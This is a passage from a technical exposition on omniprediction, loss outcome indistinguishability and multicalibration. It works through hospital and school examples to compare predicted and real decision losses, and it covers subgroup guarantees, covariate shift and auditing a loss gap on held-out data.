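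E[D(p*, q)] = E[D(p*, p)] + E[D(p, q)], to within ε, for every rival model.

With squared distances, this is Pythagoras's theorem for the triangle whose corners are the truth, the forecast and the rival model, with the right angle at the forecast.

The formula is loss OI with the terms rearranged. On real labels, the rival's loss exceeds the best response's by E[D(p*, q)] − E[D(p*, p)]. On simulated labels, p is the true probability, so the excess is E[D(p, q)]. Loss OI requires the two excesses to differ by at most ε.

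The 400 patients whose forecasts were calibrated and multiaccurate, but not multicalibrated, provide an example. The infection rates in the four cells, taken as the true probabilities, are 0.3 and 0.3 for the older patients and 0.1 and 0.5 for the younger ones. Suppose a rival model uses only age and gives 0.5 to the older patients and 0.1 to the younger. The average squared distance from truth to rival is 0.06, which is the sum of the average squared distances from truth to forecast (0.01) and from forecast to rival (0.05). For a rival that gives 0.3 to everyone, the sum is 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.01.

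The angle is a right angle because calibration makes the error p* − p average to zero when weighted by the forecast, and multiaccuracy makes it average to zero when weighted by the rival's score.

The distance from truth to forecast is the same whichever rival we consider, so the model in the class that is closest to the forecast is within 2ε of being the closest to the truth. A hospital that wants a simple score nurses can add up by hand could fit it to the purchased forecasts, using patients whose culture results it never collected. The score would be nearly as good as one fitted to real outcomes.

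### The earlier route through multicalibration

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues had already obtained omnipredictors in 2021 without using simulated labels. They assume that the predictor is multicalibrated for C, and that every loss is Lipschitz and convex in the action. Convexity means that the loss of an average action is never more than the average loss of the actions. The proof considers all the patients with the same forecast v and weakens the rival in steps:

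1. The rival may choose many different actions for these patients. Replace them with two, the average action among infected patients and the average among the uninfected. By convexity, this cannot raise the rival's loss. No real rule could do this, because it would have to know the labels, but it gives a lower bound on the rival's loss.
2. Multicalibration means that, among patients with the same forecast, the rival's action is almost uncorrelated with the label. The two averages are therefore almost equal, and because the loss is Lipschitz, replacing both with the overall average changes it very little.
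3. The rival now takes one action for everybody with forecast v. The best single action for them is k(v), since a fraction v of them have an infection.

If the multicalibration error is α and the loss changes by at most M per unit of action, the best response loses at most 2αM more than the rival decision rule.

This route requires multicalibration only for the rivals themselves, and one predictor then works for every convex Lipschitz loss. The loss OI route requires multiaccuracy for functions of the rivals, which can be a much richer class. For generalized linear models the class is no richer, and loss OI gives a stronger guarantee from a weaker condition. When the outcome is a number, *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) similarly replaces multicalibration for the rivals with calibrated multiaccuracy for functions of them.

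Multicalibration also protects against rules that combine a group with the forecast. For the same 400 patients, with losses of 3 and 1, the best response treats those with a forecast of 0.4 and loses 240. A doctor who also treats all the older patients loses 220. Calibrated multiaccuracy for the age groups allows this, but multicalibration would rule it out, because the infection rate at each forecast would then equal that forecast within each age group.

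However, the multicalibration argument needs convexity. Suppose a quarter of patients have 0 points on a risk score, half have 1 point and a quarter have 2 points, and the infected patients are exactly those with 1 point. The score is uncorrelated with infection, so a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated for it. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, any decision based only on this forecast has an average loss of 0.5, while treating everyone with at least 1 point has an average loss of 0.25. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that multicalibration for a class of scores doesn't give omniprediction against thresholds of those scores, or for non-convex losses. The forecast does violate the level-set condition, because it is too low by 0.5 for every patient with 1 point.

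Even where multicalibration guarantees that the best response beats a rival, it doesn't guarantee the size of the lead. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a label equal to their product. The forecast is even odds for everyone, and the rival's action is the average of the three signs. This forecast is perfectly multicalibrated for the rival. Under the loss (y − a)⁴/4, the best response is 0, with a loss of 0.25 on both real and simulated labels. The rival's loss is 0.81 on simulated labels and 0.59 on real ones, so the best response leads by 0.56 on simulated labels and 0.34 on real ones. The leads differ by 2/9 (the paper's theorem has 4/9, but the averages in its proof give 2/9). They differ because the label is uncorrelated with the rival's action but correlated with its cube, and the expanded loss includes the product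 of the label and that cube.

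## Must good decisions come with small gaps?

Loss OI guarantees omniprediction, but the three-sign example showed that omniprediction doesn't guarantee loss OI. Most known methods for building omnipredictors still enforce multicalibration or a related condition. In *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* (2023), Gopalan, Kim and Reingold asked whether some such condition is unavoidable. In October 2026, Casacuberta and colleagues proved that it isn't. An omnipredictor can even be badly wrong about the average outcome.

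A forecast can be far off and still lead to the right decision. If a hospital treats patients whose forecast is above 0.25, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 both lead to treatment, so it loses nothing when patients with a true probability of 0.3 get a forecast of 0.9. An omnipredictor has to work for many losses with different cut-offs, which leaves less room for error.

### Moving a forecast towards the truth

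Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if q is an omnipredictor and each r(x) lies between q(x) and the true probability p*(x), then r is also an omnipredictor for the same losses and rivals, with the same tolerance. The predictor r can equal p* at some x and q at others.

It is enough to show that the move never raises the expected loss for any single patient. We can assume that the loss is proper, since any loss can be turned into a proper one. The expected loss of stating q when the true probability is p* is then

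H(q) + (p* − q) · H′(q),

which is the height at p* of the line that touches the curve H at q. Because H bends downwards, this height can only fall or stay the same as the point of contact moves towards p*. For squared loss and p* = 0.6, it is 0.40 for a forecast of 0.2, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, and 0.24 for the correct forecast.

For example, a forecast leads to the wrong treatment decision only if the cut-off for treating lies between the forecast and the true probability. Moving the forecast towards the true probability leaves fewer cut-offs in between. So, averaged over patients, best responses to r lose no more than best responses to q, whose loss exceeds any rival's by at most the tolerance.

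### The parity example

Suppose each patient's record is a list of two or more random bits, and the label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. Each rival rule looks at only one bit. Half of the patients with a 1 in that bit have label 1, and so do half of those with a 0, so one bit alone doesn't help predict the label. A forecast of 1/2 for everyone is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for these rivals, which makes it an omnipredictor for all convex Lipschitz losses.

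Now suppose we raise the forecast to 1 for the patients with label 1 and leave it at 1/2 for the rest. Every new forecast lies between the old one and the true label, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its forecasts average 3/4, while only half of the patients have label 1.

The table compares losses per patient. The rivals here also include rules that take the same action for everyone.

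| Loss | Predicted loss | Real loss | Best rival's real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case 3, needless treatment 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Missed case 1, needless treatment 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Squared | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

No rival does better in any row. But with the first loss, the hospital treats everyone and its loss is twice what it expected. With the second, it treats exactly the infected patients and has no loss, although it expected some.

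The gap for squared loss is zero only because all the errors are at predictions of 1/2, the blind spot. Loss OI still fails for squared loss. A rival that always predicts 0 has a loss of 0.75 on simulated labels and 0.50 on real ones, so the best response has a lower loss than the rival by 0.625 on simulated labels and by 0.375 on real ones.

### How common are such predictors?

The same construction works for any omnipredictor that is far from the true probabilities p*. Let α be its average distance from p*. Either the forecasts that are too high or those that are too low account for at least half of that distance. If we keep that group and replace every other forecast with p*, the remaining errors all have the same sign and can't cancel, so the average forecast is wrong by at least α/2. In the parity example, α is 1/2 and the average forecast is wrong by 1/4.

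An omnipredictor can be far from the truth whenever the labels follow a yes-or-no function that the rivals can barely guess better than chance. If no rival's correlation with the function exceeds ε, then predicting 1/2 for everyone is an omnipredictor with a tolerance proportional to ε. Such functions exist for any class of rules with short descriptions and a sufficiently varied population, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. If the function must also be efficiently computable, the argument needs unproven assumptions, which Casacuberta and colleagues describe as weaker than the ones cryptography depends on.

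Nobody would build these predictors, since anyone who can compute them already knows the labels. The theorem shows that good decisions don't guarantee accurate forecasts, but it is only weak evidence that the omnipredictors people train have large gaps.

Large gaps could still arise in practice if somebody improves only some of the forecasts. Suppose the hospital with the flat forecast of 0.18 gets a rapid test that finds 100 of the 180 infections and gives no false positives. The hospital raises those 100 forecasts to 1 and leaves the other 900 at 0.18, although only 80 of these patients, or 8.9%, are infected. With losses of 3 and 1, the real loss falls from 0.54 to 0.24 per patient. By the theorem, hospitals with other losses do no worse after the update. But the predicted loss is now 0.486, about twice the real one, whereas the two were equal before.

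### Why loss OI does need calibrated multiaccuracy

For loss OI, Casacuberta and colleagues prove the opposite. Their proof uses a neutral action, such as stating 1/2 under squared loss, which has the same loss whichever label occurs. Suppose the rivals include every rule that takes one fixed action for all patients, and loss OI holds with tolerance α.

1. Consider the rival that always takes the neutral action. Its loss doesn't depend on the labels, so its gap is zero. Any change in the best response's lead over this rival must come from the best response's own gap, which is therefore at most α. This is decision OI.
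2. Now consider any other rival. Its gap is the change in the lead plus the best response's gap. Each is at most α, so the rival's gap is at most 2α. This is hypothesis OI.

Decision OI is weighted calibration and hypothesis OI is multiaccuracy for the weightings ∂ℓ(c(x)), so loss OI is equivalent, up to constant factors, to a weighted form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Loss OI does not require a small expected calibration error. The ten alternating forecasts had small gaps, but their expected calibration error was not small.

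A loss may have no neutral action. With losses of 3 and 1, the only actions are treating, which has weight −1, and waiting, which has weight 3. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the real obstacle is a loss whose weight hardly varies between actions. If every infected patient costs the hospital 5 whatever it does, and there are no other losses, every rule has the same loss. All the leads are zero, so loss OI holds for any forecast, and the hospital's budget can be wrong by any amount.

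Two actions with clearly different weights are enough to rule this out. Let e be the average error. The gap is −e for treating everyone and 3e for treating nobody. Under loss OI, the best response's gap is within α of both, so they differ by at most 2α and |e| is at most α/2. The best response's gap is then at most 1.5α. If every infected patient also costs an extra 5, the same calculation gives 3α. So if the predicted lead over both "treat everyone" and "treat nobody" is right, the hospital's budget is nearly right too.

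### Rivals that change with the forecast

The parity predictor would do much worse than a doctor who noticed that patients with a forecast of 1/2 never have an infection. Omniprediction doesn't require the predictor to match this doctor, because the doctor's rule uses the forecast as well as the record.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold define a stronger guarantee that covers such doctors. In swap omniprediction, an opponent picks a loss and a rival rule separately for each forecast value. The best responses must do as well as the rival rules, up to the tolerance. The name comes from swap regret in online learning, which measures what a decision maker would have gained by swapping every use of one action for another.

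Their example has two yes-or-no features, with all four combinations equally common. The forecast depends only on the second feature.

| | Forecast 1/8 | Forecast 7/8 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability without the first feature | 0 | 1 |
| True probability with the first feature | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The first feature raises the risk among patients with the low forecast and lowers it among those with the high one. These effects cancel overall, so no single weighted sum of the features can make use of the first feature. The forecast is calibrated and multiaccurate, and it satisfies loss OI exactly for generalized linear models. But an opponent with a separate rule for each forecast value can predict the true probabilities, which lowers the squared loss by (1/8)² = 1/64.

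Gopalan, Kim and Reingold prove that swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration for convex losses that satisfy mild conditions. In swap multicalibration, the worst group may differ from one forecast value to the next.

To see why swap multicalibration is necessary, suppose that among patients with forecast v, the average of c(x) · (y − v) is α for some rule c with values between −1 and 1. Swapping v for v + α · c(x) changes their average squared loss by −2α² + α² · E[c(x)²], a fall of at least α². If an omnipredictor withstands such swaps with tolerance δ, its swap multicalibration error is therefore at most √δ. Because this argument uses only the squared loss, a predictor that withstands swaps for squared loss also withstands them for every other convex loss in the family, with a larger tolerance.

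Swap multicalibration is only slightly stronger than ordinary multicalibration. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold show that the standard algorithms for multicalibration already achieve it. They also show that rounding the forecasts of any multicalibrated predictor makes it swap multicalibrated, although their bound for this is loose. An ordinary error of 0.001 guarantees only that the swap error is at most 0.3.

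Swap loss OI applies the same idea to the leads. They must be nearly the same on real and simulated labels at each forecast value, even if the loss and the rival change with that value. The table lists what each guarantee requires for convex losses.

| Guarantee | Opponent's choice | Condition on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | one loss and one rule | multicalibration for the rivals is sufficient but not necessary |
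| Loss OI | one loss and one rule | weighted calibration, and multiaccuracy for the weightings ∂ℓ(c(x)): necessary and sufficient |
| Swap omniprediction | a loss and a rule for each forecast value | multicalibration for the rivals: necessary and sufficient |
| Swap loss OI | a loss and a rule for each forecast value | multicalibration for the weightings ∂ℓ(c(x)): necessary and sufficient |

Neither loss OI nor swap omniprediction implies the other. The two-feature forecast satisfies loss OI for generalized linear models but not swap omniprediction. The three-sign forecast satisfies swap omniprediction, because it takes only one value and an opponent has nothing to switch between, but it fails loss OI for the fourth-power loss. For generalized linear models, whose weightings are the rivals' own scores up to sign, swap loss OI and swap omniprediction are equivalent.

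A decision maker who requires decisions that withstand swaps therefore also gets a small gap for the best response, since multicalibration includes calibration. But the guarantee on the gap is weaker than the guarantee on the decisions. A swap tolerance of 0.0001 limits the expected calibration error only to 0.01, and the gap to 0.01 times the largest weight.

### Do algorithms do more than they need to?

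Many algorithms for omniprediction still work by making the gaps small. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), for example, combines calibration at thresholds with multiaccuracy and then applies the loss OI argument. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that such algorithms "might be sacrificing efficiency", because there are more omnipredictors than predictors that satisfy loss OI.

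For proper losses, there is little evidence that requiring loss OI wastes data. The need for extra data that Gibbs and Tibshirani found applies only to methods that require a small expected calibration error, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) shows that it remains even if the predictor can randomise. Loss OI doesn't require a small expected calibration error, so any improvement from dropping loss OI would have to come from less computation or smaller constants.

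Large gaps can also be a problem for the buyer, depending on whether the buyer has labels. A hospital that gets culture results for 1,000 patients, with losses between 0 and 3, can measure its average loss with a standard error of at most 0.05, so it can use an omnipredictor with large gaps and ignore the predicted loss.

A hospital that has to choose between vendors before any results arrive can't do this. With losses of 3 and 1, the forecast by age has a predicted loss and a real loss of 0.46, while the flat forecast updated with the rapid test has a predicted loss of 0.486. A hospital that compared predicted losses would buy the forecast by age, although its real loss is nearly twice that of the updated flat forecast.

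## What do small gaps guarantee for subgroups?

A hospital can have no loss gap overall and still misjudge the loss of its older patients. Suppose again that it forecasts a 0.18 chance of infection for every patient, with a loss of 3 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment. The hospital treats nobody and expects an average loss of 0.54 per patient, which matches the real average. But 30% of the patients over seventy have an infection, so their real average loss is 0.90, while that of the younger patients is 0.30. The forecast understates the older patients' loss by 0.36 and overstates the younger patients' loss by 0.24. These errors cancel overall because there are 400 older and 600 younger patients.

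A gap in a smaller group is easier to miss in the overall gap, because a smaller opposite gap among everyone else cancels it. If the gap is 0.5 for 5% of the patients, a gap of −0.026 for the other 95% makes the overall gap about zero.

### The gap on a group

To rule this out, we can choose a class of groups and require a small gap on each. Let 1_S(x) be 1 if the patient is in group S and 0 otherwise. The condition is

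|E[1_S(x) · (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a(x))]| ≤ ε for every group S in the class.

This is the earlier formula for the loss gap, with the terms for patients outside S multiplied by zero. The average still runs over all patients, so we divide by the group's share P(S) to get the gap per member. For the older patients the expression is 0.144, so the gap per member is 0.144/0.4 = 0.36.

When the actions are best responses, the condition limits the surprise on S, which is the difference between the real loss per member and the loss the forecast implies:

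|E[ℓ(y, k(p(x))) | S] − E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x))) | S]| ≤ ε/P(S).

It also limits how much better a rival rule c could do on S, provided that the rival's own group gap is at most ε. Best responses have the lowest simulated loss for each patient separately, so they also have the lowest average over any group. Therefore

Let y be the real label, ỹ a label drawn from p(x), and k(p(x)) the action that minimizes expected loss under p(x). Suppose that, for both k(p(x)) and a competing rule c(x), the real and simulated losses, counted only on a subgroup S defined by x, differ by at most ε in expectation. Then E[ℓ(y, k(p(x))) | S] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x))) | S] + ε/P(S) ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x)) | S] + ε/P(S) ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x)) | S] + 2ε/P(S). The first and third inequalities use the bound on the gap, and the second holds because k(p(x)) is optimal for labels drawn from p(x).

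The competing rule can differ from group to group. A hospital with one protocol for diabetics and another for patients over seventy can compare the forecast with each protocol on the patients it covers.

### How small the tolerance has to be

Both guarantees weaken as the group shrinks. With ε = 0.01 and a group of 5%, the real loss can differ from the expected loss by 0.2 per member, and a rival rule can do better by 0.4 per member. Suppose everyone in the group has a forecast of 0.05, so the hospital lets them wait and expects a loss of 0.15 each. The condition allows a real loss of 0.35 each, which corresponds to an infection rate of almost 12%. The guarantee would therefore be of little use to a ward that budgets from the forecast.

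Reducing the surprise to 0.02 requires ε = 0.001. Patients outside the group add nothing to the average and so add no noise. With these numbers, about 21,000 patients are therefore enough to estimate the group's expression with a standard error of 0.001. If the group were the whole hospital, the same precision would take about 430,000.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) makes the tolerance depend on the size of the group S. It allows an error per member of ε/√P(S) instead of ε/P(S), where P(S) is the group's share of the population. For ε = 0.01 and a group of 5%, that is 0.045 instead of 0.2. The square root matches how sampling uncertainty grows as groups shrink. Among 10,000 patients, the group has 500 members, and an average over 500 cases is uncertain by roughly 1/√500, or 0.045.

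### Multiaccuracy is enough only for rules that ignore the forecast

If a rule picks actions from the record alone, its weight on S, 1_S(x) · ∂ℓ(c(x)), is a function of the record, so its group gap is a multiaccuracy error. If the rule treats everyone in S the same way, the forecast has to be right on average in S. If it treats some members and not others, the forecast has to be right on average among the treated members and among the untreated ones.

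A best response also depends on the forecast, so being right on average in the group isn't enough. The table shows this for the 400 patients whose forecasts were calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated. It gives losses per patient, again with losses of 3 and 1.

| Group | Follow the forecast: expected | Follow the forecast: real | Treat the whole group: expected | Treat the whole group: real |
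|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Younger | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The hospital correctly predicts the loss from treating a whole age group, because the forecasts are right on average in each group. But it underestimates its loss from following the forecast on older patients by 0.20. It would expect a lower loss from following the forecast than from treating all older patients, when the loss would actually be higher.

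Multicalibration prevents this. If the multicalibration error for S is α, the group gap of any best response is at most α times the largest weight. Here α is 0.05 and the largest weight is 3, so the group gap can be at most 0.15. The actual gap is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Full multicalibration, like a small expected calibration error, is a stronger condition than decisions require. Balakrishnan and colleagues use a weaker condition, step calibration, which extends proper calibration to groups and rivals. For every group S, every rival and every pair of thresholds v and w, it takes the members of S whose forecast is at most v and whose action under the rival is at most w. The average error over S, counting all other members as zero, must be at most ε/√P(S). Setting w to its maximum leaves a condition on the forecast alone, which controls the surprise, and setting v to its maximum leaves a condition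 on the rival alone.

Some condition of this kind is hard to avoid. The neutral-action argument of Casacuberta and colleagues also works when the averages are taken over a single group S. If the rivals include a neutral action and the best response's predicted lead over every rival is accurate on S, the best response's own gap on S must also be small.

### Overlapping groups and the choice of class

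If groups don't overlap, a hospital could train a separate model for each. But an eighty-year-old diabetic woman belongs to several groups, and the best models for those groups may give her different probabilities. The group condition avoids this problem because it applies to a single predictor, and the true probability p* satisfies it for all groups, however they overlap.

A guarantee for two groups does not extend to their overlap. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of older women, older men, younger women and younger men, and gives them all the same treatment. If the forecast is too low by 0.1 for older women and younger men, and too high by 0.1 for older men and younger women, it is right on average for women, men, older patients and younger patients, even though it is wrong for all four combinations of age and sex.

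The group expression adds up contributions from each member, so some guarantees do carry over to groups outside the class. If the class contains S and the group of all patients, the expression for everyone outside S is at most 2ε. If it contains S, T and their union, the expression for their overlap is at most 3ε. A group that differs from S by only a few patients is also nearly covered, because the two expressions differ by at most the largest weight times the share of patients in only one of the groups.

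Including every combination of features can leave the smallest groups without a useful guarantee. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, since each feature can be required, excluded or ignored. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, which is about 11, so their number is not a great obstacle. But the groups that fix all ten features have an average share of about 0.1%. For a group of that size and ε = 0.01, the bound ε/P(S) is about 10, which is more than any loss in the example.

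Someone also has to choose which features to record. Rothblum notes in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that a set of features may be informative for the general population but contain little of use about a minority. Suppose the records contain each patient's temperature, but infected patients over seventy rarely have a fever. A forecast of 0.30 for every patient over seventy could have no gap on any group that the records can define. The hospital would know its loss on these patients exactly, but the loss would be high.

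Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that a decision maker who wants to discriminate could delete the features that define a group, or compare the predictor only with rules that work badly for that group. They recommend scrutinising the choice of groups and comparison rules separately from the guarantee. For a hospital that buys forecasts, this means asking the vendor for the list of groups and adding groups of its own.

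### Learning one predictor for every group

Rothblum and Yona were the first to use outcome indistinguishability to build a predictor that competes with other rules on many groups. They start from agnostic learning, which looks for a rule nearly as good as the best in a class without assuming that any rule in the class is correct. If one simple rule is perfect for a large group and another is perfect for a small one, an ordinary learner can choose the first and have a low average loss while doing badly on the small group. Rothblum and Yona require a single predictor to do nearly as well on each group as the best rule in the class for that group.

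They build one test for each pair of a group and a rival:

1. The test receives a batch of patients with their records, their forecasts and either real or simulated labels.
2. It keeps the patients in the group and computes the average loss of the best response and of the rival.
3. It outputs 1 if the best response's loss is lower than the rival's plus a small allowance.

The best response is optimal on simulated labels, so the test outputs 1 almost every time, as long as the batch contains enough members of the group. If the predictor is outcome indistinguishable for these tests, the tests must also output 1 almost every time on real labels. That can happen only if the best response is nearly as good as the rival on that group in reality.

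The batch has to be large enough to include members of the smallest group the guarantee covers. If that group makes up 5% of patients, the test needs at least twenty patients for each member it uses. The total data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, so going from a hundred pairs of groups and rivals to a million only triples that factor. But the bound also contains 1/τ⁴, where τ is the tests' tolerance. For a failure probability of 5%, Rothblum and Yona set τ to 0.0125, which makes this factor about 41 million, before multiplying by the batch size. The theorem shows that a polynomial number of patients is enough, but that number may be more than a hospital could collect.

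These tests only check whether the best response or the rival has the lower loss, so they don't limit the surprise. A predictor can pass them even if it is wrong about both losses. A small group gap is a stronger condition that guarantees both the comparison and a limit on the surprise.

The method works for some losses that are not averages over patients, such as a group's calibration error. Rothblum and Yona study which losses allow one predictor to satisfy every group. When each single patient has exactly one best prediction, this is always possible only if we can find an optimal prediction for each patient from that patient's record and true probability, without looking at the rest of the population. The reason is that the groups may include each patient alone as well as the whole population. The single-patient groups then determine every prediction, and if those predictions aren't also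 best for the whole population, no predictor can satisfy every group.

They give an example of a loss that fails. Suppose 80% of people are of type A and have label 0, while types B and C have 10% each and label 1. The loss counts wrong guesses and adds a much larger penalty for guessing different labels for A and C, which a fairness rule treats as similar. The competing predictors guess the same label for everybody.

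| Group | Best rival | Its share of errors | Guess this requires for type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | always 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | always 0 | 1/9 | 0 |

No predictor can give type C both labels. This conflict never arises with an ordinary loss ℓ(y, a) averaged over patients, because the best response to p* is optimal for each patient and therefore for every group.

### Many losses as well as many groups

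Rothblum and Yona's method fixes the loss before training. Balakrishnan and colleagues drop this restriction. Their "panpredictor" must do nearly as well as the best rival for every loss in a family and every group in a class. In their example, several people use the same forecast of a medical event. An intensive-care doctor cares about the share of wrong calls, an actuary cares about the squared loss, and each looks at a different, overlapping set of patients.

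They prove that step calibration is enough, using the same argument as for loss OI but with every average taken inside a group. They assume that, for each label, the loss rises and falls by at most 1 in total as the action moves from 0 to 1. The weight ∂ℓ is then nearly a combination of steps, as with the V-shaped losses, so a small average error for every step keeps the gap small for all of these infinitely many losses. A step error of 0.01 on the whole population guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.10.

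This takes surprisingly few patients. If the predictor may randomise, the number grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for a single loss on a single population. For a predictor that always gives the same answer for the same record, the bound is 1/ε³. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ε = 0.01 gives 10,000 patients in the first case and a million in the second. In 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues left open whether this difference is unavoidable and how much more data a fast algorithm would need.

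### Nothing for one individual

A single patient is a group with a very small share. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, ε = 0.01 allows a surprise of 10 for any one of them, so the bound excludes nothing. The difficulty isn't only in the bound. For a patient with true probability p*(x), the true expected loss minus the forecast loss is

(p*(x) − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a(x)).

This is zero only if the forecast is exactly right or the loss of the action doesn't depend on the label.

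Zhao and Ermon (2021) prove in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* that if a forecaster states a range of probabilities and the true probability is outside it, the true expected loss is also outside the range of losses that the forecast implies, unless the action's loss is the same for either outcome. In their example, a customer, Alice, gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. A service forecasts a 50% chance that it will work, so she expects to gain $4. If her true chance is 10%, her expected loss is $0.80, and she can't learn this from the service's average accuracy.

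Zhao and Ermon address this with insurance, in the form of a bet. Alice pays the service $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. The service should accept, because the bet is fair at its own forecast of 50%. With this bet, Alice gains exactly $4 whether or not the product works. In general, the payment that removes all uncertainty is (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a), the same product that appears in the loss gap.

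The average cost of insuring every customer is the loss gap, so a seller with a small gap can afford to insure everyone. But if only some customers take up the insurance, the average cost is the gap on that group. With the flat forecast of 0.18, insuring all patients would cost nothing on average, while insuring only those over seventy would cost 0.36 each. A customer who knows that the product won't work could also bet just to collect the money. Zhao and Ermon protect the seller with an algorithm that keeps adjusting the forecasts in response to past gains and losses. The seller's average loss then shrinks to zero even against such customers, as long as stakes are limited. In a simulation with real flight-delay data, an airline that accepted such bets increased its own revenue and the total benefit to itself and its passengers.

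Insurance makes the total predictable without making the forecast more accurate. It works better for losses that money can repay, such as a missed connection, than for those it can't, such as an untreated infection.

### When the population changes

Suppose a second hospital buys the flat forecast. Its infection rates by age are the same as the first hospital's, but 80% of its patients are over seventy instead of 40%. It also treats nobody and expects a loss of 0.54 per patient, but its real loss is 0.78. The forecast by age, which gives 0.30 for older patients and 0.10 for younger ones, would still have no gap between expected and real loss.

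This case, in which the mix of records changes but the true probability for each record does not, is known as covariate shift. Let ω(x) be how many times more common the record x is in the new population than in the old one. The gap in the new population is then an average over the old one:

new gap = E[ω(x) · (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a(x))].

In the example, ω is 2 for older patients and 1/3 for younger ones. The group expressions are 0.144 and −0.144, so the new gap is 2 × 0.144 − 0.144/3 = 0.24. If both expressions were at most ε in absolute value, the new gap would be at most (2 + 1/3)ε. The guarantee for a group S is the special case in which everyone in the new population belongs to S, so ω is 1/P(S) inside S and 0 outside.

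Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, turn this into a method. They choose a set of possible weights ω in advance and train the predictor to have small gaps for every loss multiplied by every ω in the set. A hospital can then use the forecasts as usual without knowing how its population differs from the original one. This can require a more complex predictor, because the bound on its size grows with the square of the largest weight.

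The usual alternative, propensity reweighting, estimates ω for one new population and reweights the old data to match, so it must be redone for each hospital. *HappyMap* (2023) notes that if we only want to estimate an average in the new population, such as its infection rate, multiaccuracy for a set of weights is enough to do nearly as well as the best reweighting in that set. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites earlier studies in which multicalibrated predictors matched reweighting and often beat it, both overall and on subgroups.

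All of this depends on the true probabilities staying the same. If the infection rate among older patients with the same records rises from 30% to 45%, the forecast by age is wrong for them, and no reweighting of the old records would have revealed it. It also requires that every kind of patient in the new hospital already occurs in the old one. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that changes in the link between record and outcome are especially common in tabular data, because of missing variables and confounding. It proposes multicalibration for weightings that depend on the outcome as well as the record. If a predictor satisfies this on the old data, adjusting its forecasts can hardly improve it in any of the new populations covered. But the chosen weightings must cover the new population, and nobody can check that from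 the old data alone.

### When forecasts affect outcomes

The examples so far used a blood culture taken before treatment, so the decision couldn't change the label. Decisions based on forecasts of death or of leaving school can change the outcome. Kim and Perdomo describe warning systems that identify pupils at risk of not graduating. If a school uses these forecasts to help those pupils graduate, the forecasts will look wrong.

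The solution is to forecast a probability p(x, a) for each action a, instead of one number for each person. Simulated labels then come from p(x, a(x)), the forecast for the action the rule takes, and the best response is the action with the lowest expected loss under its own forecast. The proof of omniprediction then works as before, with each rule evaluated on the outcomes it would produce.

The losses can now also reflect a goal of changing the outcome. A school that only wants pupils to graduate has a loss of 1 − y, whatever the action. An example adapted from Kim and Perdomo has two kinds of pupil and two support programmes. Each programme suits a different kind of pupil, giving that kind a 0.8 chance of graduating and the other kind a 0.2 chance. If the school assigns programmes at random, half the pupils in each programme graduate, and so do half of each kind. A logistic regression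 with one term for the kind of pupil and one for the programme therefore forecasts 1/2 for all four combinations, which gives the school no reason to choose either programme. The mistake shows up as a gap under the rule that gives all pupils the programme that suits them, where the expected loss is 0.5 and the real loss is 0.2.

The main limitation is that Kim and Perdomo's learning method needs records from a trial that assigned actions at random. With two programmes, about half the pupils in the trial will have received whatever a given rule would have chosen for them, so the school can evaluate rules it has never used. Records of past decisions are harder to use, because teachers may have sent the most motivated pupils to one programme, and Kim and Perdomo leave learning from such records to later work. Combining the method with the weights ω extends the guarantee to schools with a different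 mix of pupils. But Kim and Perdomo assume that decisions affect only outcomes, not who the pupils are or what their records contain. If families responded to the system by changing schools, or pupils by changing whatever it measures, the guarantee would no longer apply.

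## How is the gap measured and audited on data?

Once its culture results are in, a hospital can estimate the loss gap from three things per patient: the forecast, the action and the label. It multiplies each patient's error by the weight of the action and averages over the n patients:

estimated gap = (1/n) · Σ (y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a).

The patients must be held out, meaning that the vendor didn't use their labels to train or adjust the predictor. A flexible model can memorise labels used this way, so its errors on those patients can be smaller than its errors on new ones.

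The hospital could also draw a simulated label for each patient and subtract the simulated loss from the real one. This gives the same answer on average but is noisier. If the forecasts are right, the real label of a patient with weight w contributes a variance of p(1 − p)w². The simulated label is an independent draw with the same variance, so it doubles the total, and the hospital needs twice as many patients for the same precision. The formula avoids this extra noise by using p(x), the average value of the simulated label.

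For the 1,000 patients with the purchased forecast, whose weights are 9 and −1, the products would have a standard deviation of 1.77 if the forecasts were right. The standard error of the gap would then be 1.77/√1,000 = 0.056 (0.079 with drawn labels). The observed gap of 0.72 is 13 standard errors from zero, too far to be due to chance. For a 95% range around the gap, the hospital should use the standard deviation of the observed products, which is 2.90 because infections were more common than forecast. The range is 0.54 to 0.90.

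### How many cases?

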